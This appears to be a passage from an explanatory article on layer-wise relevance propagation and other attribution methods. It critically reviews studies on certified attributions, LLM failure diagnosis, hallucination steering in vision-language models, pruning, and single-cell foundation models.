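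Anani and colleagues compared twelve attribution methods on 100 photographs. When they computed attributions at the level of the input pixels on ResNet-18, LRP had the second-highest share of certified pixels, after RISE, a perturbation-based method that covers random parts of the image. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients had almost no certified pixels.

LRP also did well on two checks of whether its certified pixels were meaningful. In grids of four photographs, these pixels fell almost entirely in the correct photograph when K was 10%. Removing the top certified pixels also caused one of the steepest drops in the network's confidence. These results are stronger evidence for LRP than stability alone, because a useless map can be very stable. In the final layer, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation had the highest certification rates, but they produced almost constant patterns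 and located the correct photograph no better than chance.

The results apply to one composite of LRP rules, with epsilon in the fully connected layers, z-plus in the convolutional layers and the bounded-pixel rule in the first layer. The certificates provide no evidence about LRP on transformers, because Anani and colleagues did not test it on their vision transformer. They cited the difficulty of extending LRP, although AttnLRP had appeared the year before.

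The certified radius of 0.10 is also small. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1, changing every value by one brightness level out of 255 moves the image a distance of about 1.5, fifteen times the radius. Nobody would notice this change, but the guarantee does not cover it. The radius allows a one-level change in only about 650 of the values.

A larger radius requires either more noise or stronger agreement. More noise left more pixels uncertified for most methods, including LRP. When Anani and colleagues required 95% agreement instead of 75%, the share of certified pixels fell to zero for every method. This was unavoidable with 100 copies, because if the true agreement were exactly 95%, all 100 would still agree about 0.6% of the time, and 99.9% confidence allows at most 0.1%. Certifying even one pixel would take at least 135 copies, all in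 agreement.

The amount of computation rises with the number of copies. With 100 copies, LRP needs 100 forward and 100 backward passes instead of one of each. RISE, which used 6,000 masks per explanation, needs 600,000 runs of the model for a single image. LRP's speed is an advantage here, but certification requires altered inputs, which LRP otherwise does not need.

The certificate covers whether a pixel belongs to the top K%, not its relevance or whether it counted for or against the prediction. A bank, for example, could not use it to guarantee that debt contributed −6 to a score.

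*Certified Circuits* (2026) applies the same technique to circuits, the parts of a network that researchers select to explain a behaviour. It guarantees that the decision to include or leave out a component stays the same under limited edits to the dataset used to find the circuit. Both kinds of certificate assume that the network is fixed, so neither protects against the retraining that Heo and colleagues studied.

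## What use on real models has shown

Researchers test the attributions themselves for faithfulness and stability. They have also applied LRP and DLBacktrace to working models to learn why the models fail, to change their behaviour and to make them smaller.

### The horse classifier

The best-known case dates from the early years of LRP. Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, a 2025 retrospective from one of the institutes that developed the method, describes an image classifier that performed well on pictures of horses. Explanations of its predictions showed that it relied on a copyright watermark found on many horse pictures rather than on the animal. The problem had not shown up in its accuracy, presumably because the test pictures carried the same watermark.

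A heatmap that highlights a watermark is a reason to suspect that the model relies on it. Confirming this requires an intervention, such as erasing the watermark from a horse picture or pasting it onto a car picture, to see whether the classification changes. The retrospective does not describe how the researchers checked the finding.

A case like this can show that an attribution led someone to a hypothesis that an intervention then confirmed, but not how often attributions mislead, because people seldom publish the results when a heatmap leads to nothing useful. Even a method that was usually wrong could produce a few famous successes. Studies that report the outcome of every case they started with are more informative.

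### Why a language model chose the wrong word

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, started from 926 failures of small Qwen3 language models on four standard benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), GAIA2 (long tasks for AI agents), MATH and EvalPlus (programming). For each failure, they located the first wrong token and looked for an alternative that would have put the model back on course. They then used AttnLRP to divide the difference between the two tokens' scores among the input tokens:

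relevance to divide = score of the wrong token − score of the better token

Input tokens with positive relevance pushed the model toward the error, and those with negative relevance pushed it toward the better choice. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, when "and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the request had no negative relevance, so it did not push the model toward "and". In a model with 4 billion parameters, the same word had clearly negative relevance.

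Only about a fifth of the failures were suitable for this analysis. The main obstacle was finding a single replacement token that corrected the answer, so the method leaves out errors that build up over many steps. The number of usable cases is unclear, because the percentages that Tan and colleagues report work out to about 145 on IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, but an appendix gives 57.

The relevance of the input tokens was enough to explain 34 of those 57. For the other 23, the researchers built attribution graphs, which trace how relevance moves between tokens from layer to layer. Some of these graphs were informative. In one case, a model was supposed to repeat a request and then give its answer, but it kept copying the instructions. The graph showed evidence for the correct token rising sharply in layer 16, before evidence for the wrong one overtook it in later layers. Tan and colleagues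 did not confirm this account by altering those layers.

Many mathematical errors remained unexplained. In the first round of labelling, two annotators classified a failure pattern in 18 of 21 IFEval cases but only 5 of 16 MATH cases. In one unexplained error, a model continued "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" with a 0 instead of a 1. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining such an error would require tracing the calculation through individual neurons, whereas their graphs combine all the neurons at each token.

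The explanations also depended on human judgement. The most common diagnosis was that the model had given too little weight to a relevant token, which requires somebody to decide how much weight the token deserved. Annotators chose among three failure patterns, and they agreed in 39% to 58% of cases before discussing their criteria and in 83% afterwards, though Tan and colleagues measured the later agreement only on EvalPlus.

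They checked the attributions on 60 failures by masking the highest-ranked input tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the plain gradient. Both versions of LRP succeeded in every case. This is good evidence that both find tokens that drive an error. The small gap between them gives little reason to prefer either.

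Tan and colleagues call the check's success rate a "fix rate", but a model that drops one wrong token may choose another wrong one. They also did not mask random tokens for comparison. More importantly, masking the highest-ranked tokens cannot confirm the most common diagnosis, that a token received too little weight, because such a token is not among them. Testing that diagnosis would require strengthening the neglected instruction, for instance by repeating it, and checking whether the error disappears.

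Tan and colleagues also ran larger models on the same IFEval failures. When a larger model avoided the error, relevance shifted toward negative values, which they interpret as evidence of a genuine improvement. Part of this shift is arithmetic, because the score difference is negative when a model scores the better token higher, and total relevance must then also be negative if relevance is even roughly conserved. The change in the instruction's relevance is more informative. It went from zero or slightly positive in the smallest model to clearly negative in the larger ones, as one would expect if the larger models had learned to take account of the instruction.

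### Steering a model toward the picture

Models that accept pictures or sound sometimes describe things that are not there, an error called hallucination. Allouche and Keshet used AttnLRP to ask whether this happens because the models rely too much on text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, AttnLRP assigned only about 10% of the relevance to image tokens.

They then used relevance to change the model's behaviour. Their method, Learning Inference-time Modality Enhancement, shares the abbreviation LIME with the perturbation-based method but is unrelated to it. For each token that the model generates, it works as follows:

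1. Calculate the relevance of all the input tokens for the next output token.
2. Adjust the keys and values in the attention layers slightly, so that more of the relevance falls on image or sound tokens. A penalty discourages large changes to the model's predictions.
3. Repeat these steps, usually seven times, then generate the token and discard the adjustments.

The model's weights never change. The table shows results on POPE, a set of questions about whether a named object is in a picture, and CHAIR, a measure of invented objects in picture descriptions.

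| Model | POPE accuracy, before | POPE accuracy, after | Sentences with an invented object, before | Sentences with an invented object, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.8% | 87.9% | 52.0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 83.7% | 87.3% | 46.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.3% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 21.2% |

The method also raised Qwen2-Audio-7B's accuracy on questions about whether a recording contained a certain sound, from 56.2% to 63.4% in the easiest version of the test and from 50.1% to 53.1% in the hardest.

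The gains do not show that relevance is a much better guide than other signals. On POPE, V-ITI, which changes the model's internal representations without measuring relevance, raised LLaVA's accuracy to 87.0%, less than one point below Allouche and Keshet's method. Part of that method's improvement on CHAIR may also come from mentioning fewer objects. LLaVA's descriptions mentioned 75.2% of the objects actually present without the method and 72.0% with it. Invented objects fell from 15.8% to 13.0% of all the objects named, but MemVR, a competing method, also reached 13.0% while mentioning 80.8% of the objects present.

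Allouche and Keshet's strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which they varied which tokens gained or lost relevance. The unmodified LLaVA model answered 83.2% of the questions correctly.

| Tokens targeted | Accuracy with relevance raised | Accuracy with relevance lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 83.4% | not tested |
| All image tokens | 90.4% | 82.7% |
| Image tokens covering the object in question | 92.1% | 79.8% |

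Accuracy rose when the right part of the picture gained relevance and fell when it lost relevance, while random adjustments to the model had no effect. This pattern would be hard to explain if the relevance scores were unrelated to what the model used. The researchers acted on a suggested cause and the model's behaviour changed as predicted, whereas the horse heatmap only suggested a cause.

However, every question in this experiment was about an object in the picture, because an absent object has no region to target. The model could err only by overlooking a real object, so the experiment did not test whether it invented objects that weren't there. A change that only made the model more likely to answer "yes" would also have scored well. The full POPE benchmark includes absent objects, and accuracy rose there too, but Allouche and Keshet did not run the random and reversed versions on it.

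The method also requires a lot of computation, because changing the relevance means calculating how the relevance responds to each adjustment, several times for every generated token.

### Pruning by relevance

Relevance can also guide pruning. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work improved the trade-off between size and accuracy by using LRP or Integrated Gradients to prune convolutional networks and vision transformers.

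In a medical-image study by Malik and colleagues, the makers of DLBacktrace, some networks tolerated the removal of 40% to 50% of their units, but at 50% accuracy fell by an average of about 20 percentage points, even with LRP. These results support a more modest conclusion than the paper's claim that hospitals could remove that share of a network's units without loss. Malik and colleagues removed units by setting their weights to zero, which does not by itself make a network smaller or faster, and they give no measurements of speed or memory.

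*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) suggests two further reasons for caution. Mishra pruned attention heads from language models that write out their reasoning before answering. To measure a head's importance, Mishra replaced its output with its average output and recorded how much the model's prediction error rose, rather than using LRP.

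The result depended heavily on which predictions Mishra scored. In two models with 1.5 billion parameters, removing 12% to 13% of the heads left accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 points lower when Mishra ranked the heads using the final answer rather than the reasoning. The reasoning usually states the answer already, so the model only has to copy it, and scoring the final answer gives little information about which heads helped work out the answer. In one model, a single head received 97% of the total importance, which left the order of the others almost arbitrary. Results for two larger models varied too much to show which ranking was better. LRP also has to start from some output score, so anyone who uses relevance to prune a reasoning model must also choose which predictions to score.

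The other problem is that rankings of single neurons can be unreliable. When Mishra ranked neurons on two separate halves of the data, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons. The effect of removing one neuron was smaller than the calculation's rounding error, and the effects of removing neurons individually did not add up to the effect of removing the group. Malik and colleagues also ranked individual units, but in image networks, where Mishra's result may not hold.

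### Choosing propagation rules for cell models

Single-cell foundation models are networks trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues used LRP to examine whether these models rely on biologically meaningful genes (*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, 2026). They studied Cell2Sentence, which adapts language models to cells represented as lists of gene names, and scGPT, a transformer built for gene data.

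They first chose which propagation rules to use by running a removal test on each architecture. The table gives the area between the two removal curves, and higher is better.

| Attribution method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with CP-LRP's attention rule | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP with AttnLRP's attention rule | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
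| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose AttnLRP's rule for Pythia and scGPT, and CP-LRP's rule for Gemma2. Neither rule was best for every model, even for two language models given the same kind of gene list, so a rule that worked well on one transformer may not be the best choice for another.

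This sensible procedure weakens the claim that LRP needs no perturbed inputs. Explaining a cell still requires none, but the researchers selected the rules by altering inputs and observing the output. As in the loan example, the replacement value can determine which rule looks right, so anyone who tunes rules this way implicitly chooses a baseline.

Tuning rules on a test also makes the test weaker evidence. If an analyst tries several rules and keeps the one with the highest score, that score partly reflects the search, an advantage unavailable to comparison methods without adjustable rules. The large gaps between LRP and gradient × input are unlikely to have arisen this way, but the gap between 1.198 and 1.160 on Pythia could have. An analyst who tunes rules should therefore report the replacement used and check the chosen rule against a different kind of evidence.

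Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked relevance scores against lists of marker genes, which biologists use to recognise cell types. The lists were compiled without reference to the models' predictions. High relevance identified marker genes much better than high activity did. For subtypes of blood cells, relevance matched the marker genes more closely when the model's prediction was correct than when it was wrong.

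Cell2Sentence lists genes from the most to the least active, and relevance was concentrated at the start of the list. The model may use those genes because their activity is informative, or it may simply favour early positions, and the attribution looks the same in both cases.

### A gene network with known links

Biologists rarely know which genes control which others, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also simulated cells with 128 genes whose links they set themselves. They trained a model to predict how a cell responds when an experimenter changes one gene, and used LRP to measure how much the prediction relied on the input that identifies the changed gene.

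The researchers then removed that input, and the results supported these scores. The correlation between predicted and actual responses fell from 0.506 to 0.035, and the relevance scores correlated with the resulting changes in output (rank correlation 0.81). The share of relevance on this input also correlated with the accuracy of the predictions (rank correlation 0.90). Users could therefore treat a low share as a sign that a prediction is unreliable, at least in this simulated setting.

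LRP was less useful for discovering the links themselves. When every link was available for checking, relevance recovered them about as well as the model's own predictions, so the backward pass added little. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then simulated a more realistic case, in which a biologist knows only the links to the six genes that respond most strongly to each change. Relevance recovered these links better than chance, both when the researchers compared it with randomly chosen target genes and when they shuffled which gene had been changed.

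In a stricter comparison, relevance matched the true gene network no better than it matched scrambled networks in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing links. Relevance had identified genes that respond strongly, but it had not distinguished those that the changed gene controls directly. With only the two easier comparisons, the same scores would have seemed to show that relevance had discovered gene regulation.
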